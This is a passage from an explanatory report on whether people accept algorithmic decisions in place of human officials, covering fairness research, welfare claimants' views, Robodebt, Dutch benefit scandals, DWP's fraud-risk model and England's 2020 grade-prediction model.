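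The premise about human decision-makers is the weakest. Officials also apply rules mechanically, especially when the queue is long, and the discretion that lets them allow for bad luck also lets them act on prejudice. A few of Lee's participants thought a carefully designed algorithm could keep race, gender and sexual orientation out of hiring. In Lee's factory story, people mentioned glitches and bias as reasons not to trust the algorithm completely, but nobody mentioned that a manager might make a mistake, perhaps because they were imagining an ideal manager.

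### "Nobody heard me"

Procedural fairness theory, which comes from research in legal and organisational psychology, explains why a hearing might matter even when it changes nothing. Its central finding is that people care how a decision was reached as well as whether it went their way, so someone can lose and still think the decision just. Binns and colleagues set out four kinds of justice that this research distinguishes:

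- Procedural justice concerns the process and reasoning behind a decision.
- Distributive justice concerns whether people got what they deserved.
- Interactional justice concerns whether the decision-maker treated them with dignity and respect.
- Informational justice concerns whether the explanation was candid, thorough and suited to the person.

These judgements affect one another. A good explanation helps people assess the process, and people who think the process is fair are more likely to think the result is fair. Earlier research also found that people care more about procedure when a decision goes against them.

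The theory seems to apply partly to machines. In an online study of 325 people, Binns and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between thinking an automated process was fair and thinking its outcome was deserved (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A 2001 analysis of 45 studies in organisations and other institutions found a corresponding correlation of 0.48. The studies asked their questions in different ways, so the higher figure does not show that procedure matters more when a machine decides.

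From this theory, someone who feels unheard could argue as follows:

1. Before a serious decision, a person should be able to put her case to whoever decides.
2. Putting a case requires a listener who can understand it and change their mind.
3. A fully automated decision has no such listener.

Psychologists often measure whether people feel heard by asking if they could express their views and feelings during the procedure. Binns and colleagues dropped that question after early testing because participants found it hard to interpret, partly because the cases were invented and partly because the question did not suit a computer. The study's ratings do not measure whether people felt heard, but in the interviews one participant objected that with an automated system "there's no sense of negotiation".

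In Lee's hiring story, several participants said the applicant would be frustrated that no human had looked at his application. In the human version, the manager read his application along with thousands of others and gave him no hearing, yet participants still rated this 5.78 out of 7 for fairness. Perhaps people only wanted someone to read what the applicant had written, not to have a conversation with him.

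A fair decision does not always require a hearing. An examiner who let only one student explain her essay before marking it would be unfair to the others. A borrower with nothing to add may prefer an immediate answer over an interview next week.

Being heard may not require a listener who understands. A borrower may care only that what he says can change the result. If a lender's website lets a plumber upload his contracts for the spring and raises his credit limit when he does, it helps him more than a sympathetic clerk who can't depart from the score. But the website works only for circumstances that somebody anticipated, and people most want a hearing when theirs were left out.

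A fully automated decision has no human listener by definition, but many human decisions lack one too. An official who decides from a form, without meeting or phoning the claimant, has heard her only in a weak sense.

### "Being scored is degrading"

Lee asked participants how the worker in each story would feel and combined the answers into a scale, with higher scores meaning more positive emotion. For hiring, the average was 4.55 with a manager and 3.75 with an algorithm. For evaluation, it was 4.39 with a manager and 3.23 with an algorithm. Participants expected the worker to feel worse with an algorithm in these two stories, although Lee had predicted weaker emotional reactions to algorithms because they have no intentions. Some called evaluation by a machine disrespectful, and one said the job applicant would feel "like a machine being chosen by a machine". Participants who read about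 managers sometimes said the worker might be proud that the manager had confidence in him.

The complaint is about respect, and it has three premises:

1. Respecting a person means judging her as an individual.
2. A score judges her by what other people did.
3. Leaving the judgement to a machine also denies her the recognition that comes with another person's attention.

Respect does not always require individual judgement. A 60-year-old who is too young for a state pension is unlikely to feel insulted by the age limit, even though it takes no account of her health. People seem to mind being put in a category more when it implies something about their character or ability, for example that they are a bad risk.

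A score may also rest on the person's own record. One of the people Binns and colleagues interviewed objected to comparing an employee with others because "he isn't the same person". Another accepted the refusal of a loan to someone with existing debts because that applicant had already shown he could not repay. An essay mark also concerns the student's own work. When a score rests on other people's records, a human can use it in the same way. A loan officer who looks up default rates in a table and turns the plumber down has reduced him to a percentage without any software. This part of the complaint is therefore about statistical prediction, and putting a person in charge would not address it.

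Dealing with a human does not guarantee respectful recognition, since officials can be contemptuous. Some claimants may also find it easier to disclose debts or an illness on a form than to a stranger. Lee cites a 2012 experiment by Shank in which people judged coercive behaviour to be more just when it came from computer agents than from human ones, possibly because an insult requires someone who intends it. Some of the people Binns and colleagues interviewed thought that words such as "fair" hardly applied to a computer that does what its operators tell it to. But people in the institution chose to use the computer, and a claimant can reasonably take offence at that choice.

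### "I have lost control"

The argument about control runs as follows:

1. People should have some control over the powers that affect their lives.
2. Human officials give them some, because people can question officials, persuade them and hold their superiors to account.
3. Automation removes this control.

Wuttke and colleagues analyse this using principal-agent theory, which concerns how someone who delegates a task can keep control over whoever carries it out. They treat the public as the ultimate principal. When an office uses a system that its own staff do not understand, citizens lose control because the officials who are supposed to act for them have lost it too.

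Participants given the human version of the stories averaged 4.14 on the scale for lost control, slightly above its midpoint of 4. This counts against the premise that officials give people control. Automation made people feel worse about control, but they didn't feel much control when a human decided either.

Control over one's own case can also be unfair to others. A claimant who can charm an official, or who knows the right words, gains an advantage over other claimants. Claimants without this advantage may be glad of a system that takes it away because nobody can charm it.

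Finally, automation can give people more control. A published rule lets a claimant check whether she qualifies before she applies. A lender's website can show the plumber at once that he would qualify for a smaller loan. One participant interviewed by Binns and colleagues thought it right to refuse a borrower while telling him what would have led to approval. Such information gives people some control over their next application, but no say in the criteria.

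Experiments in which people keep some power over the result support the same conclusion. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes a 2019 study in which participants found an algorithm's allocation of resources fairer when they could adjust it. The participants were themselves affected by the allocation and needed no official to change it. A 2020 study in the same review found that human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, although people still rated purely human decisions higher. This suggests that the power to step in does not make up for everything people value in a human decision.

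### When people prefer the algorithm

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm's is at least as good. The term became well known through a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Lee suggests that people may do this because they think algorithms cannot learn from their errors. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster. The strength of the aversion varied.

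People do not always avoid algorithms, however. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, concluded that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They also point out that the paper on aversion is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although others often cite it as if it were about how much people use algorithms in general. The two findings are compatible, because a person may start out trusting a calculation more than someone's opinion and lose that trust after a conspicuous mistake.

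People who like algorithmic advice may still reject an automated benefits office. This would not be inconsistent, because they can ignore an estimate they asked for but not a refusal of benefits.

Studies of decisions about people give more direct evidence for acceptance. In a 2020 study by Araujo, Helberger and colleagues, people often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. Wuttke and colleagues cite it among the early findings that the public favours AI under specific conditions. The 2021 review of fairness perceptions found fourteen studies comparing human and algorithmic decisions, with conflicting results. In one, on university admissions, people rated both the algorithm's procedure and its distribution of places as fairer. This is hard to reconcile with Lee's result on hiring, since both involve choosing among applicants. The applicants may have differed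 in how much they trusted the people who would otherwise choose.

The preference for humans has also appeared outside hypothetical scenarios. Lee cites a 2017 laboratory study by Lee and Baykal in which people had to divide up an actual task and thought the algorithm's division was less fair than one made by people.

In the 2025 UK experiment, people felt less in control even when the AI brought only benefits, which supports the earlier idea that automation has a drawback better service does not cancel. But the experiment also challenges part of the earlier research, because AI with benefits raised trust by 0.38 points in the bail case, although deciding whether to release a defendant seems to need as much human judgement as hiring. Either people now think machines are more capable, or being told that decisions would be faster and more consistent outweighed their doubts. The two experiments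 also measured different things, since Lee asked about trust in the decision and Wuttke and colleagues asked about trust in government. Lee expected attitudes to change as machines took over tasks that seemed to need a human, but there is little sign of this for final decisions. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would leave hiring to AI without supervision.

The result of a decision may also matter more than any of this. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that compared five styles of explanation for algorithmic decisions, in which fairness ratings depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation. All the explanations concerned algorithmic decisions, so the experiment does not prove that the outcome matters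 more than who decides. The study by Binns and colleagues included only adverse decisions, and Lee's hiring story left out whether the applicant got an interview, so neither can separate resentment of the machine from disappointment with the result.

### Two refusals for the same reason

Suppose Maria and Helen both claim help with their rent. The regulations exclude anyone with savings above £16,000, and each has £17,500. An official reads Maria's file, including a letter about her mother's illness, and refuses the claim because of her savings. Helen has sent a similar letter, but software compares her savings with the limit and refuses her claim without any person seeing it. Both refusals are correct, give the true reason, arrive on the same day and carry the same right of appeal. Does Helen have any complaint that Maria does not?

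If the regulations allow no exceptions, reading Maria's letter could not have changed the result, so leaving Helen's unread did not harm her claim. Both women can object that the limit takes no account of illness, but that is a complaint about the regulations rather than the lack of a human reader.

The answer changes if officials may waive the limit in cases of hardship. Suppose neither woman's circumstances are serious enough for a waiver. The official checked this for Maria, but nobody checked it for Helen. The software was correct to refuse Helen only because she happened not to qualify, and it would also have refused someone in real hardship. Helen can complain that the office took a risk with her claim that it did not take with Maria's. She would not have this complaint if the software could identify hardship as reliably as an official.

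Helen may also say that nobody heard her. Nobody spoke to Maria either, but the official read and understood what she had written. If the office invited Helen to explain her circumstances and then let no one read her explanation, it misled her. It could avoid this by saying clearly that software would decide. She would still have had no hearing, but a hearing could not have helped her claim, because the limit had no exceptions.

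The remaining difference is that a person considered Maria's situation and decided, knowing what it would mean for her, that she had to go without help, while nobody did this for Helen. Helen could think that if she may lose her home because the state refuses her, it owes her a few minutes of somebody's time, and better software cannot resolve that complaint. She could still think this if she accepted two points that a defender of the software might make: that the official's attention did Maria no good, and that the time would have been better spent on a claimant whose case was in doubt.

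If Maria found out that the official had looked only at the savings figure and never opened her letter, she would have the same complaint as Helen, even though a human made the decision. Helen's complaint is therefore that nobody paid attention to her case, and adding a human signature would not change that.

Suppose instead that both women have savings below the limit and both get the money. Helen would probably not complain that nobody read her letter. We can't tell from this case whether an office owes attention only to the people it turns down, because they bear the consequences, or whether her complaint about attention was partly disappointment at the result.

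The plumber's case is harder to describe this way, because his bank refused him on a prediction and had no correct reason like those Maria and Helen received. The plumber could make the same complaint about being judged by other people's records if a loan officer had relied on the same score.

Real claimants also lack Helen's certainty that the refusal is correct. If a claimant sees no sign that anyone read her letter, she has some reason to suspect a mistake. A demand for a human may therefore often be a sensible response to the risk of error, even when the claimant describes it as a matter of respect.

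### Which complaints a human could answer

Only part of the discomfort concerns the missing human as such. The table separates the complaints by what lies behind them.

| Complaint | What it mainly concerns | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The system missed a relevant fact | Error | Better questions and a separate route for unusual cases |
| Other people's records decided my case | Statistical prediction | Evidence about the person's own conduct or work |
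| Nobody can tell me what counted against me | Opacity | Clear criteria and specific reasons |
| I cannot influence or challenge the decision | Lack of control | Ways to correct the facts and change the result |
| I do not trust the office that uses the system | Distrust of the institution | Better conduct by the institution and outside checks on it |
| Nobody gave my case any thought | The missing human | A person who considers the case |

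A human may still help with complaints that are not about the absence of a human. For example, an official with enough time can find a relevant fact that the form had no place for. But the official's role is then to reduce errors, and it makes sense to ask whether better software would do this more reliably. Greater accuracy would not address someone's complaint that nobody gave her case any thought.

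People can easily mistake distrust of an institution for distrust of the machine it uses. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, confidence in an institution can lead people to trust its AI, and attitudes differ between settings that people associate with care, such as health, and those they associate with control, such as policing. A benefits office combines care and control because it supports claimants and investigates them. In the UK experiment, participants who read about purely human services rated their trust in government at only 3.21 out of 7. Moving decisions from software back to officials of the same government would not change that distrust.

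## Welfare benefits: claimants, non-claimants and the cost of a wrong refusal

Benefit claimants are less willing than other people to let AI decide claims, and non-claimants underestimate this reluctance. The gap is modest, about six points on a 100-point scale, but claimants are the ones who go without money when a claim is wrongly refused. The best-known failures of automation in welfare involved debts and suspected fraud rather than new claims, so opinions about automated refusals cover only some of the risks.

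### What software does in a benefits office

A benefits office makes several kinds of decision about each claimant, and software can stop the money at any of them.

| Stage | What software can do | When money stops without a human judging the case |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | Compare income, savings and household details with the legal conditions | The refusal goes out automatically |
| Payment amount | Recalculate the award when earnings or circumstances change | The new amount is lower, or zero, and nobody looks at it |
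| Fraud flags | Estimate which claims most resemble past fraud | The office holds back payment as soon as the flag appears |
| Debt recovery | Compare past payments with later records and calculate an overpayment | The demand or the deduction follows automatically |

A fraud flag need not cost the claimant any money if an official reviews the case before payment is due. If the office suspends payment until someone is free to investigate, the suspension is a fully automated decision, even though a person will make the final one.

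Some software only prepares a case for an official. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a tool for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits how much they can work. The tool matches each health condition a claimant enters to the closest one on a central list. Big Issue reports that the tool is right 87 per cent of the time, and that an official reviews the case and makes the final decision. A wrong match should harm the claimant only if the official misses it.

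### Faster decisions and more wrongful refusals

Software can shorten the wait for a benefits decision but refuse more people who qualify. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 3,249 participants in total, on how people weigh faster decisions against more wrong refusals.

| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
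|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share claiming benefits | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Choice offered | An official or an AI program | An official or an AI program | One of two AI programs |
| Wait with officials | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| AI faster by | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks | 0 to 50% |
| Extra false rejections by AI | 5 to 30% | 0 to 20% | 0 to 50% |
| Extra errors that cancelled out the gain in speed | 2.4 points for each week | 5 points for each week | 0.2 points for each 1% |

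A false rejection is the refusal of a benefit to someone entitled to it. In the 2022 experiments, participants saw all combinations of speed and error (36 in the United States and 20 in Britain) in random order, and rated their preference for each from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). The 2024 participants chose between two programs 30 times, so their answers show what they wanted from an automated system but not whether they wanted one.

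The bottom row of the table shows how many extra errors cancel out the appeal of a faster decision, but people may still prefer an official even when the two balance. When British participants considered a program that matched officials on both speed and accuracy, their average answer was 45.4, slightly on the official's side. If a one-week gain in speed offsets a five-point loss of accuracy, the average for a program with both would still be about 45.

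The phrase "5% more false rejections" is also ambiguous. If officials wrongly refuse 30 claims in 100, it could mean that the program wrongly refuses 35 or 31.5. Dong and colleagues report the 2022 results as percentage points. In 2024 they removed the ambiguity by telling participants that a 10 per cent higher chance meant a rise from 30 to 33 per cent. On that definition, a decision five working days sooner (12.5 per cent of the wait) made up for only a small rise in false rejections, from 30 to 30.75 per cent. An agency that read the British figure as percentage points and allowed five more wrongful refusals per hundred claims could therefore far exceed what people would tolerate.

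The people harmed are also different from those who gain. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to help with their rent and officials would approve them all. A program decides a week sooner but wrongly refuses 50 of them. The other 950 each get their money a week earlier, a total gain of 950 weeks. If each of the 50 needs an extra 19 weeks to overturn the refusal, their total loss is also 950 weeks, but each of them has gone without rent money for over four months. Anyone who never appeals loses the payment altogether.

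A right of appeal is supposed to limit this harm. Some British participants read that claimants could appeal to public servants, and they believed it, but they were not significantly more willing than other participants to let the program decide. *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), the Max Planck Society's summary of the research, states that this information slightly increased trust, but the paper itself does not establish any effect on preferences. People may have reasoned that claimants would still go weeks without the money while they appealed.

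### What claimants and non-claimants think of each other

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the program decide, whatever its speed and accuracy. The average difference was 5.9 points in the 2022 US experiment and 5.7 in Britain. In the United States it reached about 13 points when the program was only slightly faster and slightly less accurate.

In the 2024 experiment, claimants gave slightly less weight to accuracy than non-claimants did, and far less weight to speed. Halving the wait made non-claimants 19 percentage points more likely to choose a program, but claimants only 11 points more likely. Raising false rejections by half made non-claimants 64 points less likely to choose a program and claimants 58 points less likely.

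Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants care about other things that non-claimants do not recognise, but the experiments did not identify them. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Turning noise into signal* describes one possibility, the effort of fitting a life into a digital application. Welfare recipients choose carefully what to enter and leave out, and some of their fears and circumstances fit no field on the form. A faster decision is of limited use to claimants who could not explain their situation in the application.

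About half the participants in each experiment had to answer from the other group's point of view. In Britain, they earned three pence for each answer within five points of that group's real average.

| | Non-claimants' estimate of claimants' willingness | Claimants' estimate of non-claimants' willingness |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 | 6.4 points too high | 4.8 points too low |
| UK, 2022 | 4.2 points too high | 0.9 points too low (could be chance) |

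British non-claimants who had claimed other benefits before, knew a claimant or thought they might soon claim were not detectably better than other non-claimants at predicting claimants' views. Sympathy and some personal contact may therefore not be enough for people to represent those views accurately.

Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. The British result clearly supports this, but the American evidence is weaker. In 2022 the two American groups made similar-sized errors, and the estimate for claimants was uncertain because there were few of them. In 2024 each group misjudged how much accuracy mattered to the other by about eight points, but only non-claimants clearly misjudged how much speed mattered.

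The gap between claimants and non-claimants does not seem to come from the difference in wording. Claimants speaking for themselves read that they were applying for a benefit, while non-claimants read that someone else in their city was, which could have made them more relaxed about the decision. But when American non-claimants imagined applying themselves, they were still 6.4 points more willing than claimants to choose the program.

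### Whose acceptance should count

Claimants made up a fifth of the 2022 American sample, so their views had little effect on its average. For example, if non-claimants average 50 on the scale and claimants average 44, the overall average is 48.8. That figure is about right for most voters, but a minister who relied on it would overestimate the average score of claimants, who depend on the decision, by nearly five points.

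One can reasonably argue for giving everyone's views equal weight. Taxpayers fund benefits and bear the cost of fraud, and many of them may need support one day. Current claimants also have an interest in light checks, and other citizens can fairly weigh that interest against the cost. But claimants bear the consequences of errors and cannot take their claim to another state. Non-claimants can support a faster system without risking a month's rent. Dong and colleagues recommend involving potential claimants in the design of such systems, because well-meaning non-claimants may speak for them and get their preferences wrong.

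One way to reconcile these positions would be to ask everyone what system they would want if they did not know whether they would ever need benefits. This depends on people being able to imagine needing them, and the experiments suggest that non-claimants do so imperfectly, even when they are paid to be accurate.

It makes more sense to ask different people different questions. All voters should have a say in how much the state spends on benefits and their administration. Claimants should have more influence over how much waiting time must be saved to justify one more wrongful refusal, because they know what both waiting and refusal are like. People who qualify but have never applied also have a stake in this, and a survey of current claimants misses them. But no group can consent to a wrongful refusal on behalf of the person refused, who is still legally entitled to the money however many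 errors other people would tolerate.

### How Robodebt created debts

The Australian government demanded money from people who had been entitled to keep it. Robodebt was the common name for a programme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare, which began as a pilot in 2015. According to accounts by Services Australia, the agency that administers welfare payments, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, it worked roughly as follows:

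1. The agency compared the income a person had reported while on benefit with the income in tax office records.
2. If it found a difference that the person had not explained, it spread the tax office's yearly figure evenly across the fortnights of the year.
3. It worked out what benefit the person should have received in each fortnight on that average income.
4. It treated any benefit above that amount as a debt, which the person then had to disprove, often with payslips and bank statements from years earlier.

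Suppose Daniel earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefit for the second half. He earned A$26,000 in total, an average of A$1,000 across the year's 26 fortnights. Under an invented rule, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Daniel's real income | His averaged income |
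|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit he received | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,200 |

Daniel reported his income correctly, and the tax office had the right total for the year. The debt comes entirely from averaging that total, which assigns him income in months when he earned none. Averaging works when income is the same every fortnight, but people often claim benefits because their income has stopped or keeps changing. Community Legal Centres Australia explains that the law required the agency to use what a person earned in each fortnight.

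An official who checked the date Daniel's job ended could have seen the mistake. The public inquiry considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But an official instructed to use averaging would have produced the same false debt by hand. Automation mattered largely because it let the agency send so many notices. LSJ, a legal journal, reports that the scheme was sending more than 20,000 a week before Christmas 2016. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* compares a week's output with what the agency had usually produced in a year.

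The Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. That is an average of roughly A$4,300 each. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the inquiry attributed at least three known suicides to the scheme.

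The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that income averaging, as the agency used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act 1991. Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaged income as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. Albanese's government statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes Commissioner Catherine Holmes's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes also found a failure that had nothing to do with software, namely dishonesty and collusion to stop the lack of a legal basis from coming to light.

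The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear route to review of automated decisions, plain-language explanations of how they work, and access to the underlying rules for independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit such systems, and that vulnerable people get more face-to-face support.

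Compensating victims has taken much longer than raising the debts did. The government settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. Victims received about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022, then appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland announced a further A$475 million, which she said would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The law firm running the scheme expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the government abandoned averaging.

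Information Age reports that, according to the victims' lawyers, the money won or refunded could total more than A$2.4 billion. The two compensation payments come to A$587 million, and TRT World reports repayments of more than A$720 million under the 2020 settlement. The lawyers' total therefore presumably also includes debts that the government cancelled before people had paid them.

### Two Dutch failures

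Putting officials back into a process like Robodebt's may not be enough to protect claimants. Officials were involved throughout the Dutch childcare benefits affair, yet they gave parents little protection. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefit, often in full because of minor errors. A risk-scoring model helped select applications for staff to examine. The staff did not know why the model had picked a case, and they worked under harsh repayment rules in an organisation that expected to find fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

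Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check, which gave welfare applications a risk score and sent the riskiest to staff for investigation. The city tested the model for bias and adjusted it before trying it on real applications. According to the Max Planck Society, the pilot still flagged immigrants, women and parents disproportionately, and often gave applicants neither a clear reason nor an effective way to contest the suspicion. Running a pilot let the city abandon the system before it became routine. A model that looks fair on old cases can still treat new applicants unfairly, so even a carefully designed model needs its results checked.

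Dong and colleagues asked British participants how their trust in the government would change if it replaced public servants with each AI program. The less people wanted a program, the more trust they expected to lose, with a correlation of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants. The expected loss of trust was also more closely related to extra errors than to smaller gains in speed. But these answers concern an imagined policy, and people who already distrust the government may dislike its software for that reason. The experiments did not measure anyone's trust before and after a real scandal, so they cannot show whether Robodebt or the Dutch cases made the public less willing to accept automation.

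### Automated decisions at the Department for Work and Pensions

British ministers' assurances about benefits rely on a distinction between AI and other automation. In *Social Security Benefits*, a written answer of July 2025, DWP minister Western (2025) stated that the department does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment. In January 2026, Western (2026) confirmed in *Department for Work and Pensions* that the department does use automated decision-making "in some areas", but does not use AI to decide on access to its services. The department tells claimants when it has made an automated decision about them and how to ask for a human to review it.

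An earlier answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, acknowledged that some of these decisions fall under the data protection rules on solely automated decisions. None of the processes used AI, so ministers' assurances about AI do not cover them. PublicTechnology's *DWP amends personal data guidance to reflect use of ‘automated processing in* (2023) reported that the department's privacy policy indicated that humans always have the final say when it denies a benefit application. This assurance is stronger than one about AI, but it does not obviously cover cuts to a benefit that someone already receives.

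DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the fairness of the only machine learning model the department was then using at scale. Advances are repayable payments for people who need money before their first regular Universal Credit payment. The model estimates the risk that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an official, who approves or declines them. To limit bias, the official also receives some control cases and does not see a risk rating or know that the model made the referral.

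DWP's transparency record for the model, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that a human makes all payment decisions, but it mentions requests "that are approved automatically". It therefore seems that DWP can approve an advance automatically but needs a person to refuse one.

DWP compared groups of people on how often the model referred them in 2024–25 and how often officials then refused the referred requests. A value of 1 means the same likelihood as in the comparison group, and 2 means twice the likelihood.

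| Group | Compared with | Referral by the model | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97* |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

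\* Not a statistically significant difference.

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to be in the high-risk group, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.

The results for people aged 55 to 65 are the clearest sign of a problem. If the model referred 10 in every 1,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and officials refused three of them, DWP's ratios imply that it would refer 28 in every 1,000 from the older group and officials would refuse about five. About 23 older people would then go through a fraud check before getting their money, compared with seven in the younger group. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to end in refusal as referrals of UK nationals. But because the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, they were also more than twice as likely to face a check that ended in approval.

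DWP concluded that concerns about discrimination or unfair treatment were minimal, partly because an official decides every referral. It also found that requests approved by officials after a referral had a median delay of one day, compared with none for requests that no fraud control had flagged. The median gives little information about the longest waits, however. The department acknowledged that the model was working less well than expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

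In its assessment, DWP could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered its equality questions. The assessment also counted a referral as correct whenever an official refused the request. If officials were too suspicious of some group, their refusals would make the model look more accurate for that group than it was.

*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that officials rejected. DWP argues that its wider improvements in fraud control prevented much larger losses. The Public Law Project, a charity, questions whether such a small saving justifies the model. Amnesty International argues that DWP may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination. These figures predate DWP's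 *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which concerns its later assessment of the model's effectiveness.

### The case for automating more

Before DWP introduced the model and other data-driven checks, everyone who wanted an advance had to attend a face-to-face appointment. The department now pays well over a million advances a year, many on the day of the request. Returning to appointments would let every claimant speak to a person, but people would have to wait for money they need for food or bills.

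The Australian agency that ran Robodebt provides a more dramatic example. According to its 2019–20 annual report, quoted by Dong and colleagues, the agency had automated most claims processing and handled 1.3 million claims for unemployment benefit in 55 days. That many claims would normally have taken two and a half years. Few people who had just lost their jobs would have preferred to wait for an official under those conditions.

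Automation could also help people who qualify for a benefit but never claim it. A government that already holds someone's income and household details could invite them to apply, or pay them without an application. An error here usually does much less harm than a false accusation of fraud, since the person may only receive an unnecessary letter. The British public has a positive view of AI that identifies people in need of financial support, which suggests that this use would meet less resistance. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the legal reform charity JUSTICE, argues that claimants would benefit if some manual processes were automatic, but criticises the secrecy around existing algorithms.

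Officials also make mistakes. Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* reports that MPs told the department to take its own errors as seriously as claimants' errors and fraud. Dong and colleagues point out that officials may discriminate against particular groups, and that their biases vary from person to person. Fixed rules avoid this inconsistency, and correcting a software error fixes it in every later case. But software applies an unlawful rule just as consistently, as it did in Robodebt.

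In December 2025 Western defended automated decisions, saying they improve accuracy, speed up delivery and free staff to support the people who need it most. If automation does improve accuracy for a particular benefit, the experiments by Dong and colleagues are weak evidence of whether claimants would accept it there, because every program they described made at least as many wrongful refusals as officials did. Claimants might be more willing to accept a program that made fewer.

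One compromise is to let software approve claims but leave every refusal to a person, which would let staff spend their time on doubtful cases. Errors could still harm claimants, because a payment that software approves by mistake can become a debt. DWP gives this as a reason for checking advances before it pays them. A claimant who has already spent the money may find a demand for repayment harder to bear than a refusal.

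## Exam marking: judging a student's work and predicting a student's grade

Grading students by algorithm can mean predicting their grades, mainly from their school's past results, or marking what they wrote. England tried prediction in 2020 and abandoned it within days. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, does not let exam boards use AI as the only marker. There is little recent evidence on whether the public would accept automated marking, and memories of 2020 may well affect opinions of it, even though that year's grades did not involve automated marking.

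### How England predicted grades in 2020

The government cancelled the summer exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. A-level students, most of them 18, still needed grades because universities use them to choose applicants. With no scripts to mark, Ofqual designed a model that worked roughly as follows:

1. Teachers gave each student a grade and ranked everyone taking the subject at their school from best to worst.
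2. The model worked out what share of the school's students had received each grade in that subject over the previous three years.
3. It adjusted these shares if this year's students had done better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams students take at 16.
4. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
5. Small final adjustments kept national results close to those of earlier years.

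For each grade, the model predicted the share of a school's students who would get it, P, using the formula P = C + r(q − p). C is the school's past share of that grade. The term q is the share of this year's students expected to get the grade, based on their GCSE results and national data, and p is the same prediction for the school's earlier students. The factor r is the proportion of this year's students whose GCSE results were on record. If the two groups' GCSE results match, q equals p and the predicted share is the same as the school's past share.

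Suppose a class of 20 has GCSE results like those of earlier years.

| Grade | School's past share | Number available | Students who get it, by rank | Students whose teachers chose it, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 15% | 3 | 2–4 | 2–6 |
| B | 30% | 6 | 5–10 | 7–13 |
| C | 30% | 6 | 11–16 | 14–18 |
| D | 15% | 3 | 17–19 | 19–20 |
| E | 5% | 1 | 20 | None |

Eight of the 20 students get a lower grade than their teachers chose, and nobody gets a higher one. Leah, who is ranked fifth, drops from an A to a B because the school's past results allow for only one A* and three As. Her own GCSE results affect her grade only as part of the class's results. If the class had done well enough at GCSE to raise the predicted share of As from 15 to 20 per cent, there would be a fourth A and Leah would get it.

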